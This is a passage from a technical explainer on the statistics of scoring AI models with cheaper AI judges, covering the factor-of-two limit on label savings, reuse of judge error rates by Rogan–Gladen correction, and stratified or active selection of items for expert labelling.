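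Agreement also constrains the uncorrected score only loosely. Proposition 2 shows that the bias can be as large as the disagreement rate in either direction. The score is inflated most when all the judge's errors are on wrong outputs, and deflated most when they are all on right ones. A 90% agreement rate for every model would therefore guarantee the right order of two models only if their true scores differed by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement would have to exceed 99% for each of them to be enough by itself.

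They recommend looking at balanced agreement, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which carries the same information as Youden's index *J*. It does give a floor:

4*b*(1 − *b*)*J*² ≤ ρ² ≤ |*J*|.

In the running example, this places ρ² between 0.23 and 0.80, and the actual value is 0.39. In the paper's experiments, the actual values lay much closer to the lower end of the range. It also follows that, for any judge that does at least as well as chance, ρ² cannot exceed the smaller of its sensitivity and its specificity. A judge that catches only 30% of wrong outputs can save at most 30% of the labels, however reliably it passes right ones. Specificity on a strong model is therefore the first thing to check, but it is also the hardest to measure, because a random sample of 400 outputs from a model that is 90% accurate contains only about 40 wrong ones.

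### Judges that report probabilities, and judges that beat the model

A pass-or-fail verdict leaves out how confident the judge is. If the harsh judge above could indicate which of its 200 fail verdicts were doubtful, those outputs would no longer all have the same 50% chance of being right. Evaluators can often get this information by asking the judge for the probability that an answer is right, or by reading it from the judge's internal scores.

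Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to this case in Theorem 10. They replace the agreement rate with soft agreement, the average probability that the judge assigns to the true label. They also recalibrate the judge by replacing each probability with the share of outputs at that probability that are right. If the recalibrated soft agreement is no higher than the true score, tuned PPI still has a τ of at most 2.

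The proof is shorter than the one for pass-or-fail verdicts. If *R* is the recalibrated probability, its average squared error is the average of *R*(1 − *R*), and the soft agreement is 1 minus twice that error. Dividing the squared error by the variance of the labels gives 1 − ρ², so

1 − ρ² = (1 − soft agreement) / (2*b*(1 − *b*)).

When soft agreement equals *b*, the right-hand side is 1/(2*b*) and τ is 2*b*, the same cap as before. In the running example, the judge now reports 98.8% for each pass and 50% for each fail. Its soft agreement is 89.0%, just under the true score of 90%, and the formula again gives 1.64.

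Theorem 10 is weaker than the result for binary verdicts because it covers only tuned PPI. With a continuous verdict, the joint distribution of verdicts and labels can no longer be described by three numbers, and Dorner and colleagues did not find a way to bound every unbiased estimator. Chen and colleagues' work fills much of this gap. Their best large-sample estimator predicts each label from the average label at that value of the verdict, which is the recalibrated probability. Since the proof of Theorem 10 also bounds the correlation of recalibrated probabilities, the cap should hold for that estimator too.

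A similar limit applies to judges that are better than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, where ε is at most 1, then τ is at most 2/ε. Saving 90% of the labels requires a τ of 10, so the judge can make at most a fifth as many errors as the model.

The requirement is stricter for pass-or-fail verdicts. If the judge's only errors are false alarms, the arithmetic used for the harsh judge gives τ = *b*(1 + 1/ε). The last column of this table applies this formula to a model with a true score of 90%.

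| Judge's errors relative to the model's | Agreement rate | General limit, 2/ε | Best pass-or-fail judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Half | 95% | 4 | 2.7 |
| A fifth | 98% | 10 | 5.4 |
| A tenth | 99% | 20 | 9.9 |

To replace nine labels in ten on this model, a pass-or-fail judge would have to agree with the experts about 99% of the time. Human experts agree far less often than that, both with OpenAI's GDPval grader and with one another.

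### Experiments with models from 2023 and 2024

Dorner and colleagues then measured how close real judges came to the limit. For each of many pairs of judge and model, they calculated the correlation between verdicts and labels and converted it into the highest τ that any unbiased method could reach with unlimited verdicts. Their figures are therefore upper limits on the savings.

Most of the tests used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The researchers took the answers of the ten best models on HELM, a public leaderboard, as of July 2024. The judge answered each question itself, and its answers served as the answer key for the other model. The highest possible τ was below 2, often far below, except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a small and much weaker model. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

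They repeated the test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using the three best models on its leaderboard as judges. None halved the number of ground-truth labels needed, even when Palmyra-X, the strongest model they considered, judged Llama 2 7B, the weakest.

To produce probability-valued verdicts, Llama 3.1 405B assigned a probability to each of the four answer options on MMLU questions, and the verdict was the probability it gave to the evaluated model's answer. Using these verdicts raised τ for every model tested. τ remained below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

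These results fit the theory, but on MMLU and TruthfulQA the judge had to answer the question in order to grade it. Judging was therefore as hard as doing the task by design, so the experiments can't show what happens when an answer is easier to check than to produce.

MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts, is closer to ordinary grading. Experts and GPT-4 compared the same pairs of answers from six models, and the researchers dropped ties. A model's true score was the share of its comparisons that it won. The highest possible τ came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

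Theorem 6 doesn't explain that result, though, because its condition fails when the agreement rate is well above the true score, as it is for a typical model in the set. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the win rates average 50%, while GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 85% of the time. A judge that is right 85% of the time on both wins and losses has a correlation of 0.7 with the labels when the win rate is 50%, which gives a τ of 1.96. The savings probably stayed under a factor of two because GPT-4 and the experts disagreed so often, and a judge with 95% agreement would have pushed them well above two.

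All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. The theorems do not depend on which models evaluators use, but the measurements do, so the savings from newer pairs of judge and model could fall anywhere below the cap, or above it if the judge is good enough. A more recent result is no more encouraging. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared versions of coding agents and found that verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5% at 80 labelled tasks, equivalent to saving roughly a tenth of the labels.

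### When there are more than two possible answers

Theorem 6 proves slightly less than the claim that a less accurate judge saves at most half the labels. Its condition is on the agreement rate, which can exceed the judge's own accuracy when there are more than two answer options. If the model and the judge choose different wrong answers, the judge correctly marks the model's answer wrong, even though the judge didn't know the right answer either.

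Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, a judge answers 840 correctly, and both get the same 100 questions wrong. If they choose different wrong answers on 40 of those 100, the judge grades the model's answers correctly on 880 questions. Its agreement rate is 88%, above the model's true score of 85%, so Theorem 6 does not apply even though the judge is weaker than the model. The savings are still modest, with a τ of 1.39, because the judge marks as correct the 60 answers on which both made the same mistake.

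If the judge and the model never made the same mistake, the judge would catch every wrong answer, its agreement rate would be 94%, and τ would be nearly 3. A weaker judge could then save about two-thirds of the labels. This case is invented, and the MMLU results suggest that real models share too many wrong answers for it to be common. But it shows that the cap for multiple-choice tests depends partly on how often real models make the same mistakes. An evaluator can check this on a labelled sample by comparing the agreement rate, rather than the judge's accuracy, with the true score.

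### What the limit assumes

The evaluator draws the labelled items at random. The 2025 version of Theorem 5 mentions only joint samples of labels and verdicts. In the 2026 revision, Dorner and colleagues specify that the draws are independent and identically distributed and that the result concerns "non-adaptive" evaluation, in which the verdicts don't affect which outputs get labelled. This matters a great deal for the harsh judge, because four-fifths of a random sample goes to outputs that the judge passed, and experts would only confirm that those are right. Dorner and colleagues accept that cleverer sampling might do somewhat better, although savings of more than half remained rare when they split MMLU by subject.

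The method also uses only the judge's verdict on each output and, if available, the label. It does not model how either relates to the question's content. An evaluator who could predict from the text which questions the model is likely to get wrong would have information that the theorem does not account for.

The cap also requires that judging the task be about as hard as doing it, which makes it reasonable to suppose that the agreement rate will not exceed the true score. Dorner and colleagues say the cap can fail where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. They add that many applications will keep using weaker models because they are cheaper, and that a strong judge may save most of the labels in those cases. The limit also applies to people. If the majority vote of a group of crowdworkers is less accurate than the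 model, their answers can replace at most half of the expert labels.

Pooling several weak judges produces a strong one only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two or two and a half independent ones, on tasks that included deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did no better than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

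Evaluators can choose whether to require unbiased estimates. Dorner and colleagues require them because, if every model's estimate is unbiased, enough data will put the models in the right order. An evaluator who is confident that a new model scores between 85% and 95% could instead pull her estimate towards 90%. This would reduce its typical error, but if the model's true score were outside that range, the estimate would err towards 90%. The adjustment gains little with several hundred labels, but with 20 or 30 it could reduce error more than the judge does.

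Finally, Theorem 5 treats the judge's sensitivity and specificity as unknown for each new model, so the evaluator needs labels to estimate them as well as the true score. If she already knew that both were exactly 0.9, a pass rate of 82% could come only from a true score of 90%, and with enough verdicts she would need no new labels. Dorner and colleagues don't treat these rates as known because, without further assumptions, a judge's bias can vary wildly from one model to the next.

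## The case for measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them

Epidemiologists often treat error rates as known. A laboratory measures a blood test's sensitivity and specificity in a validation study, and survey teams later use those two numbers to estimate the disease's prevalence from the share of positive tests. They don't need a definitive diagnosis for anyone in the new survey. Similarly, an evaluator could pay experts once to label a calibration set, estimate an AI judge's error rates from it, and correct the scores of later models using only the judge's verdicts.

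If an evaluator measures the judge's error rates once and reuses them, the same labels serve every model the judge grades, so the number of labels needed per model could fall by far more than half. However, the evaluator must assume that the judge errs at the same rates on all of those models, which PPI does not require.

### Misclassification, double sampling and screening tests

The statistics are much older than AI judges. In *Misclassification in 2 x 2 tables* (1954), the biostatistician Irwin Bross studied comparisons of two groups in which the measurement sometimes puts people in the wrong category. If the error rates are the same in both groups, a significance test keeps its stated false-positive rate. But it misses more real differences, because the observed difference is only *J* times the true one. The judge in the running example, with a *J* of 0.8, therefore shrinks a five-point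 gap between two models to four points.

Aaron Tenenbein proposed double sampling in 1970 to correct such errors. A researcher applies a cheap, fallible measurement to a whole sample and an expensive, exact one to a random subsample. The subsample shows how often each result of the cheap measurement is right, and the full sample shows how common each result is. An evaluator with 400 ground-truth labels and 20,000 judge verdicts is doing double sampling. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Tenenbein's maximum likelihood estimate has the same large-sample variance as tuned PPI.

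Double sampling takes its exact measurements from the population under study. The next step was to use error rates measured elsewhere. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a way to correct it using the test's sensitivity and specificity. They counted a procedure as a test only if it detected the disease better than chance, which means a *J* above zero.

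### The correction and its price

The Rogan–Gladen correction starts from the formula for the average verdict, *J* × *b* + (1 − *q*), and solves it for the true score:

*b* = (average verdict + *q* − 1) / *J*.

In the running example, this gives (0.82 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.90, the true score. The judge passes 10% of wrong outputs, so even a model that got everything wrong would have a pass rate of 10%. Each extra point of true score adds only 0.8 points to the pass rate. The correction therefore subtracts 0.1 from the pass rate and divides the result by 0.8.

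Stretching the pass rate also stretches its noise. If chance moves the pass rate by one point, the corrected score moves by 1/*J* points, and since variance is a squared quantity, it grows by 1/*J*². With known error rates and *N* verdicts,

variance = Var(*v*) / (*N* × *J*²).

In the running example, the variance is (0.1476/0.64)/*N*, or about 0.23/*N*, so roughly 1,000 verdicts give the same precision as 400 expert labels. The table applies the same formula to weaker judges grading the 90% model, each with equal sensitivity and specificity.

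| Sensitivity and specificity | *J* | Verdicts that match 400 labels | Shift in the score if the assumed sensitivity is off by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 1.1 points |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2,400 | 1.5 points |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 6,200 | 2.3 points |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 27,000 | 4.5 points |

An evaluator can afford the extra verdicts, since 27,000 of them cost about $1,350 at five cents each. The main problem is in the last column, because more verdicts don't correct a wrong error rate. An error in the assumed sensitivity moves the score by roughly *b*/*J* times its size, and an error in the specificity by roughly (1 − *b*)/*J*. For a 90% model, an error in sensitivity therefore moves the score nine times as far as an equal error in specificity.

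Sometimes the evaluator can see that the error rates must be wrong. Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy, offers the correction as an online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, and notes that estimates below 0% or above 100% are inconsistent with the assumed rates. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 cannot, on average, pass more than 90% of any model's outputs. If it passes 94%, the corrected score is 105%, and the judge must be more lenient with this model than it was on the calibration set. But if the pass rate is between 10% and 90%, the corrected score looks plausible even if the error rates are wrong.

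An evaluator usually has only estimates of the two rates. If the calibration set contains *m*₁ right outputs and *m*₀ wrong ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

variance = [Var(*v*)/*N* + *b*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *b*)² *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*₀] / *J*².

They tested intervals based on this formula, with a small-sample adjustment, in simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 calibration labels. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time at every value they tried. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except near a few values.

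The formula also shows what mix of right and wrong outputs to label, which evaluators can sometimes choose when they build a calibration set separately. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a pilot of about ten of each, estimating the two error rates, and then dividing the remaining budget between right and wrong outputs to shorten the interval. A set meant for one strong model should consist mostly of right outputs, but a set meant for many models has to compromise between strong and weak ones. With the running example's judge and unlimited verdicts, a set of 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones gives a standard error of 1.2 points for a model that is 90% accurate and 2.0 for one that is 50% accurate. A set with 500 of each gives 1.5 and 1.2, respectively.

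### One calibration set for many models

Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen correction mainly because it can remain valid when the success rate changes. They separate two influences on the verdicts: how often the model is right, and how often the judge misjudges right and wrong answers. Of the two, the correction uses only the judge's error rates. A new model changes the success rate, but the error rates may stay the same if evaluators keep the same judge and instructions.

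Other methods use quantities that depend on both the judge's error rates and the share of outputs that are right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passed output is right is one such quantity. In the running example, 98.8% of passed outputs and 50% of failed ones are right. If the judge grades a model that is right 50% of the time, and its error rates stay the same, those figures become 90% and 10%. The average gap between label and verdict, which PPI uses, also changes, from +8 points to zero.

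The next table shows what happens if an evaluator takes all measurements on the 90% model and reuses them, without new labels, for three other models on which the judge has the same error rates.

| Estimate for the new model | True score 70% | True score 95% | True score 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 66% | 86% | 89% |
| Old sensitivity and specificity (Rogan–Gladen) | 70% | 95% | 99% |
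| Old average gap (PPI) | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| Old accuracy among passed and failed outputs | 82% | 92% | 94% |

The last row shows the conversion that is optimal when the labels come from the model being graded. On the 70% model, it does worse than no correction. PPI's guarantees don't cover this case, because they require labels from the population under study. An evaluator who wants to reuse old labels needs a method designed for that.

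Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the evaluated model had a true score of 50% and the calibration set's share of right answers ranged from 25% to 75%. Their estimator stayed unbiased while the alternatives became biased. The simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, so it confirms the algebra but can't show whether real judges' error rates stay fixed as the share of right answers changes. Their Chatbot Arena experiment doesn't test this either. They calibrated on a random tenth of the comparisons and scored the rest, so both sets came from the same population.

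Lee and colleagues expect the assumption to fail when the judge responds to an answer's length or style, or to the type of prompt, as well as to whether the answer is right. Suppose the judge rejects 95% of short wrong answers but only 70% of long ones, and four-fifths of the wrong answers in the calibration set are short. Its measured specificity is 0.9. A new model that is right 90% of the time, but whose wrong answers are all long, then gets a pass rate of 84% and a corrected score of 92.5%. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results in proportion to the new model's mix. Each group then needs enough labels, and the evaluator has to know which features affect the judge's error rates.

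The same applies to grades with more than two levels. The two error rates become a table of the probability of each verdict for each true grade, which Lee and colleagues invert in the same way. They simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review scores and a judge that avoided extreme scores, and used 200 calibration papers. The correction moved the count of "weak accept" papers from 312 to 265, against a true 250. It moved "weak reject" from 322 to 280, against a true 300, leaving an error of about the same size in the opposite direction. Two hundred labels are few for estimating a table with 36 entries.

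### Fifty labels per model

Suppose an evaluator has 20 models to score and can afford 1,000 labels, or 50 per model. If a model is right 90% of the time, estimating its accuracy from its 50 labels alone gives a standard error of 4.2 points. If the judge has the same error rates on all 20 models, the evaluator can estimate those rates from all 1,000 labels and use them for every model. The table assumes a pool of 900 right and 100 wrong outputs, the judge from the running example, and unlimited judge verdicts.

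| Model's true score | Standard error from the shared pool | Labels on that model alone for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 640 |
| 70% | 1.4 points | 1,030 |
| 90% | 1.2 points | 640 |
| 95% | 1.2 points | 330 |
| 99% | 1.2 points | 65 |

If all 20 models score near 90%, the 1,000 pooled labels give the same precision as about 12,800 labels under simple labelling, or about 7,800 under tuned PPI. The advantage nearly disappears for a model that scores 99%, where simple labelling with 65 labels would be as precise as using the whole pool. Almost all of that model's outputs are right, so simple labelling has little noise, while any error in the pool's estimate of the judge's sensitivity carries over to the score in full.

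Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit does not rule out reusing the judge's error rates, because their theorem applies when sensitivity and specificity are unknown for each new model. Here the other models' labels supply both rates, so the judge's pass rate determines the new model's true score.

The Rogan–Gladen correction saves labels only when its calibration labels are reused across models. To reach a standard error of 1.5 points on the 90% model, it needs about 625 calibration labels, while labelling without a judge needs 400 and tuned PPI needs 244. If the same 625 labels are reused for two similar models, the correction needs fewer labels than plain labelling, which would take 800 in total. With three similar models, it also needs fewer than tuned PPI, which would take 732.

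Pooling also makes the errors in the models' corrected scores correlated. If the estimated sensitivity is one percentage point too low, the corrected scores of all the strong models come out about one point too high. This matters when an evaluator checks each model against a fixed threshold, but much less when ranking models, because a shared correction rescales every pass rate in the same way and cannot change their order. If the judge's error rates were the same for every model, the raw verdicts would already give the right ranking.

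### When the labels come from the model being graded

Chen and colleagues compared the methods with labels and verdicts from the same source, and the Rogan–Gladen correction came last, behind even untuned PPI. With 400 random labels on the 90% model and unlimited verdicts, the formulas give these standard errors.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 1.17 points |
| Labels alone | 1.50 points |
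| Untuned PPI | 1.53 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.88 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does badly here because it uses the 400 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although they also give a direct estimate of the share of the model's outputs that is right. With unlimited verdicts, tuned PPI is exactly as precise as the best weighted average of the Rogan–Gladen estimate and the plain average of the labels. In this example, the best weights are 39% on the Rogan–Gladen estimate and 61% on the label average. The Rogan–Gladen weight is ρ², the squared correlation between verdicts and labels.

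The Rogan–Gladen variance is therefore the tuned PPI variance divided by ρ², and the correction beats labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition in terms of the error rates. For the judge in the running example, the condition holds for models with true scores between about 17% and 83%. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to be right more than about 85% of the time for the condition to hold for any model, and none of the judges that Lee and colleagues measured on Chatbot Arena met it. Dorner and colleagues' Theorem 6 shows that ρ² is at most one half for a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates. With labels from a single model, the Rogan–Gladen correction therefore never beats labels alone for such a judge.

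The penalty grows quickly as judges get worse. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI. With only 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also considerably biased, because it divides by an estimate of *J* that can be close to zero.

They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three competitors. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes per pair served as labels. Sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, so *J* was below one half in every case. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for a win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100, with Rogan–Gladen. But the standard formula for labels alone gives a width of about 24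 to 26 points at this sample size. The judges were apparently too weak for even the best method to benefit from them.

These results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' argument. The Rogan–Gladen correction discards the share of correct outputs in the labelled sample, but when that sample comes from a different model, the share is not evidence of the new model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts between models to future work. Tuned PPI is the better choice for an evaluator with plenty of labels from the model being evaluated, and the case for Rogan–Gladen depends on the labels coming from another model.

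### Assuming a range for the error rates

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course between treating the judge's error rates as fully known and treating them as fully unknown, but stays close to the cautious end. The test is meant to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit, while keeping the risk of certifying a bad model at, say, 5%. It converts the limit into the share of outputs the judge should flag at that failure rate, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

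If the limit is 25% wrong outputs, a judge that flags 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones would flag 30% (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25) of the outputs of a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 verdicts and 100 labelled outputs, 10 of them wrong, the formula passes a model only if the judge flags fewer than 24.4% of its outputs. A model that is right 90% of the time would have 18% flagged and would normally pass. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 29.2%, so uncertainty about those rates accounts for 4.8 points of the 5.6-point safety margin.

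Feng and colleagues call the resulting loss of power the "Oracle Gap", after an imaginary oracle that knows the true rates. They prove that their test always misses more good models than the oracle's test would. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, tests based on PPI usually did better than theirs but also fell short of the oracle. The advantage of their method is that the evaluator sees both of the judge's error rates and can work out whether a different judge would help. The 5% guarantee is approximate because the bound has an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow, and they warn that the guarantee may be unreliable when failures are rare or the calibration set is extremely small.

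Evaluators can close part of the gap by using outside knowledge without treating it as exact. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator state a range for each error rate, based on earlier calibration experiments or a related task, in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. Their method uses maximum likelihood and only allows error rates within those ranges. Without this restriction, it performed almost identically to tuned PPI in their experiments, as Chen and colleagues' theory predicts.

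Knowing the judge's error rates to within a narrow range can replace many labels. Suppose the evaluator is sure that the judge's sensitivity and specificity both lie between 0.88 and 0.92. A pass rate of 82% then implies a true score between 87.5% and 92.5%, without any labels for the new model. That range is slightly narrower than the 95% interval from 400 labels. Collecting more verdicts from the judge would not narrow it further, though labels could.

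If the ranges are wrong, the estimate is biased, and collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a new model's true score is 90%, but it writes in an unfamiliar style and the judge passes only 85% of its correct outputs. The pass rate falls to 77.5%. With sensitivity and specificity confined to 0.88–0.92, the highest true score consistent with that pass rate is 86.9%. Fresh labels would point to the higher score, but thousands of verdicts outweigh a few dozen labels in the calculation.

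Shen and colleagues explored this trade-off in simulations with 50 labels and 10,000 verdicts. When the stated ranges contained the true rates, their method had a lower average squared error than tuned PPI, especially with few labels or a poor judge. Tight ranges centred far from the true rates introduced bias that could cancel this gain or make the method worse than tuned PPI. Wider ranges made the estimates somewhat less precise but more robust to this error.

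They also tried ranges based on real data. A small Qwen model classified toxic comments and a larger Llama model judged its answers, again with 50 labels. The ranges came from a separate hate-speech dataset, where the judge had caught 94.8% of the classifier's mistakes and wrongly flagged 6.3% of its correct answers. On the toxic comments, the true figures were 93.9% and 5.3%. With the ranges from the other dataset, the method had the lowest error of the practical estimators they compared. But the classifier and the judge were the same on both datasets, so the experiment shows only that error rates can carry over between similar tasks. It didn't test whether they carry over between models.

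## The case for choosing which items experts label

When experts label 400 random outputs in the running example, the judge has typically passed 328 of them, and the experts overturn only four of those verdicts. The other 72 are outputs that the judge failed, even though these cause most of the noise in the estimate.

An evaluator can have experts label a larger share of the outputs that the judge failed than of those it passed. The factor-of-two limit does not cover this design, so it may save more expert labels. The evaluator also needs an estimator that stays unbiased when the labelled sample no longer resembles the full set of outputs.

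### Dividing the labels between passes and fails

In stratified sampling, an evaluator divides the outputs into groups called strata, draws a random sample within each, and weights each group's average by the group's share of all outputs. With the judge's verdicts as strata, the running example gives

estimate = 0.82 × (accuracy among labelled passes) + 0.18 × (accuracy among labelled fails).

The two weights come from the judge's verdicts on all the outputs, so they don't depend on how many labels each group gets. The evaluator can therefore label outputs the judge marked as fails at ten times the rate of those it marked as passes without biasing the estimate, as long as she picks outputs at random within each group.

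The split does affect the noise. If *W* is a group's share of the outputs, σ is the standard deviation of the labels within it, and *m* is the number of labels it gets, then

variance = sum over groups of *W*²σ²/*m*.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that, for a fixed total number of labels, this is smallest when each group's number is proportional to *W* × σ. Here σ is about 0.11 for passes, of which 98.8% are right, and 0.5 for fails, of which half are right. Multiplying each σ by its group's share *W* gives 0.09 for both groups, so half of the labels should go to the fails. The table shows what different splits of 400 labels achieve.

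| Split | Labels on passes | Labels on fails | Standard error | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 328 | 72 | 1.17 points | 1.64 |
| Neyman | 200 | 200 | 0.90 points | 2.78 |
| Nearly everything on fails | 40 | 360 | 1.50 points | 1.00 |

The proportional split is exactly as precise as tuned PPI with random labels. Moving 128 labels from passes to fails accounts for the whole increase from 1.64 to 2.78. The last row shows that moving too many labels can leave an evaluator no better off than without a judge.

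### Giving each output its own chance of a label

Two strata ignore a lot of information, because some passes are more doubtful than others. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance of labelling vary from one item to the next. Let *f* be a prediction of an output's label, for example the judge's verdict. Let π be the output's chance of being labelled, and let ξ equal 1 if it gets a label and 0 if it doesn't. Their estimate is

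estimate = average over all *N* outputs of [*f* + (*s* − *f*) × ξ/π].

The evaluator uses the prediction alone for each unlabelled output. If an output is labelled, the evaluator takes the label minus the prediction, divides it by π, the output's probability of being labelled, and adds the result to the prediction. When that probability is 1 in 82, the difference is multiplied by 82 so that it also represents similar outputs that were not labelled.

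The evaluator sets π before she sees the label, so ξ equals 1 with probability π whether the output is right or wrong. The average of ξ/π is therefore 1, and the average of the whole term is

*f* + (*s* − *f*) × 1 = *s*.

The estimate is unbiased as long as every output has some chance of being labelled, no matter how bad the predictions are or how much that chance varies between outputs. If the labelling probability π is the same for all outputs, the estimate is the ordinary PPI estimate.

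Suppose the judge grades 20,000 outputs, passing 16,400 and failing 3,600, so the average verdict is 82%. Experts label 200 of the passes and 200 of the fails. Among the labelled fails, they typically find 100 correct outputs. Each has a gap of +1 and a weight of 18, and together they add 9 points to the average. Among the labelled passes, experts typically find two or three incorrect outputs. Each has a gap of −1 and a weight of 82, and together they subtract about one point. The corrected estimate is 90%.

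Zrnic and Candès derive the variance and the labelling rule that minimises it:

variance = (1/*N*) × {Var(*s*) + E[(*s* − *f*)² × (1/π − 1)]}.

The best π for an item is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error on that item, measured as the square root of the expected squared error. Researchers don't know this size in advance, so they estimate it from the predictor's own confidence or with a second model trained on earlier errors. In a sequential version, they update both the predictions and the labelling rule as labels arrive.

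τ also depends on the choice of *f*. If *f* is the accuracy within each group (98.8% or 50%), the best rule is the same as Neyman's, and τ is 2.78. If *f* is the raw verdict, the best possible τ in the running example is only 1.90.

Zrnic and Candès take the numbers of labels and outputs as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also work out how many verdicts to buy for each label. At $86 per label and five cents per verdict, their rule has experts label about one in 71 of the outputs the judge passes and one in 16 of those it fails. Experts always label very doubtful outputs. If the judge is equally unreliable on every output, the best policy is to label at random, so choosing items helps only when the judge's errors are concentrated on some kinds of item.

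### Why the factor of two no longer applies

Combining Neyman's rule with the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a formula for τ. For passes, *W* × σ is the square root of the share that is right and passed times the share that is wrong and passed. The same holds for fails, so

passes: √(*bp* × (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*))

fails: √(*b*(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)*q*).

With Neyman's split, the variance is the square of their sum, divided by the number of labels. Labels alone have a variance of *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*. Dividing the second by the first gives

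τ = 1/(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))².

This result is derived rather than measured. It assumes unlimited verdicts and an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates well enough to split the labels optimally.

The true score *b* cancels out, so τ no longer falls as the model improves. The table uses a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9.

| Model's true score | τ with random labels | τ with chosen labels |
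|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 2.78 |
| 99% | 1.07 | 2.78 |

If sensitivity and specificity are equal and above about 85%, τ exceeds 2, even for a model far more accurate than the judge.

Choosing which items experts label helps most when a harsh judge never passes a wrong answer. With a specificity of 1, the formula becomes 1/(1 − *p*). On the 90% model, the harsh judge described earlier has a sensitivity of 8/9, so τ is 9, compared with 1.8 under random labelling. Experts need to look only at the fifth of the outputs that the judge fails, and 45 labels give the same precision as 400 without a judge. If the harsh judge's agreement rate and the model's true score both equal *x*, τ is *x*/(1 − *x*), which grows without limit as *x* approaches 1, compared with 2*x* under random labelling.

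This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' theorem. The squared correlation between the harsh judge's verdicts and the labels is still below one half, as the theorem requires, but correlation determines the savings only when the labelled outputs are a random sample.

The figure of 9 holds only if the judge never passes a wrong answer. In the next table, the sensitivity stays at 8/9 but the judge passes a few wrong answers.

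| Wrong outputs that the judge passes | τ with random labels | τ with chosen labels | Share of labels that passes need |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 9.0 | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.77 | 5.5 | 22% |
| 5 in 100 | 1.68 | 3.5 | 39% |
| 10 in 100 | 1.57 | 2.6 | 49% |

If the judge misses 1 in every 100 wrong outputs, the result of random labelling barely changes, but the gain from choosing which items to label shrinks by more than a third. An evaluator who wrongly assumes the judge misses none, and labels only the outputs it fails, gets a biased estimate. If the judge misses 5 in every 100 wrong outputs, the model with 90% accuracy is estimated at 90.5%, and labelling more of the failed outputs doesn't correct the error.

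### Guessing where the judge is wrong

The evaluator has to divide the labels before she knows how often the judge errs in each group, but the split doesn't have to be exact. In the running example, any split that gives the passes between 18% and 82% of the labels does at least as well as labelling at random. With 10% of the labels on passes, τ falls to 1.00, and with 5% it falls to 0.53, so she would need nearly twice as many labels as without a judge.

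For pass-or-fail labels, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as twice the chance that the prediction is wrong. Here that uncertainty is 2.4% for a pass and 100% for a fail, so labelling in proportion to it puts exactly 10% of the labels on passes. The best rule puts more labels on passes because it uses the square root of the chance of error, which falls much more slowly as the chance gets small.

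Near-zero uncertainty estimates can inflate the variance, so Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with uniform random labelling. In their sequential experiments, each gets half the weight. With the running example's verdicts as strata, this would raise the share of labels on passes from 10% to 46% and τ from 1.00 to 2.76. Neyman's split does not need this protection, and mixing it with uniform labelling in the same way lowers τ only from 2.78 to 2.49.

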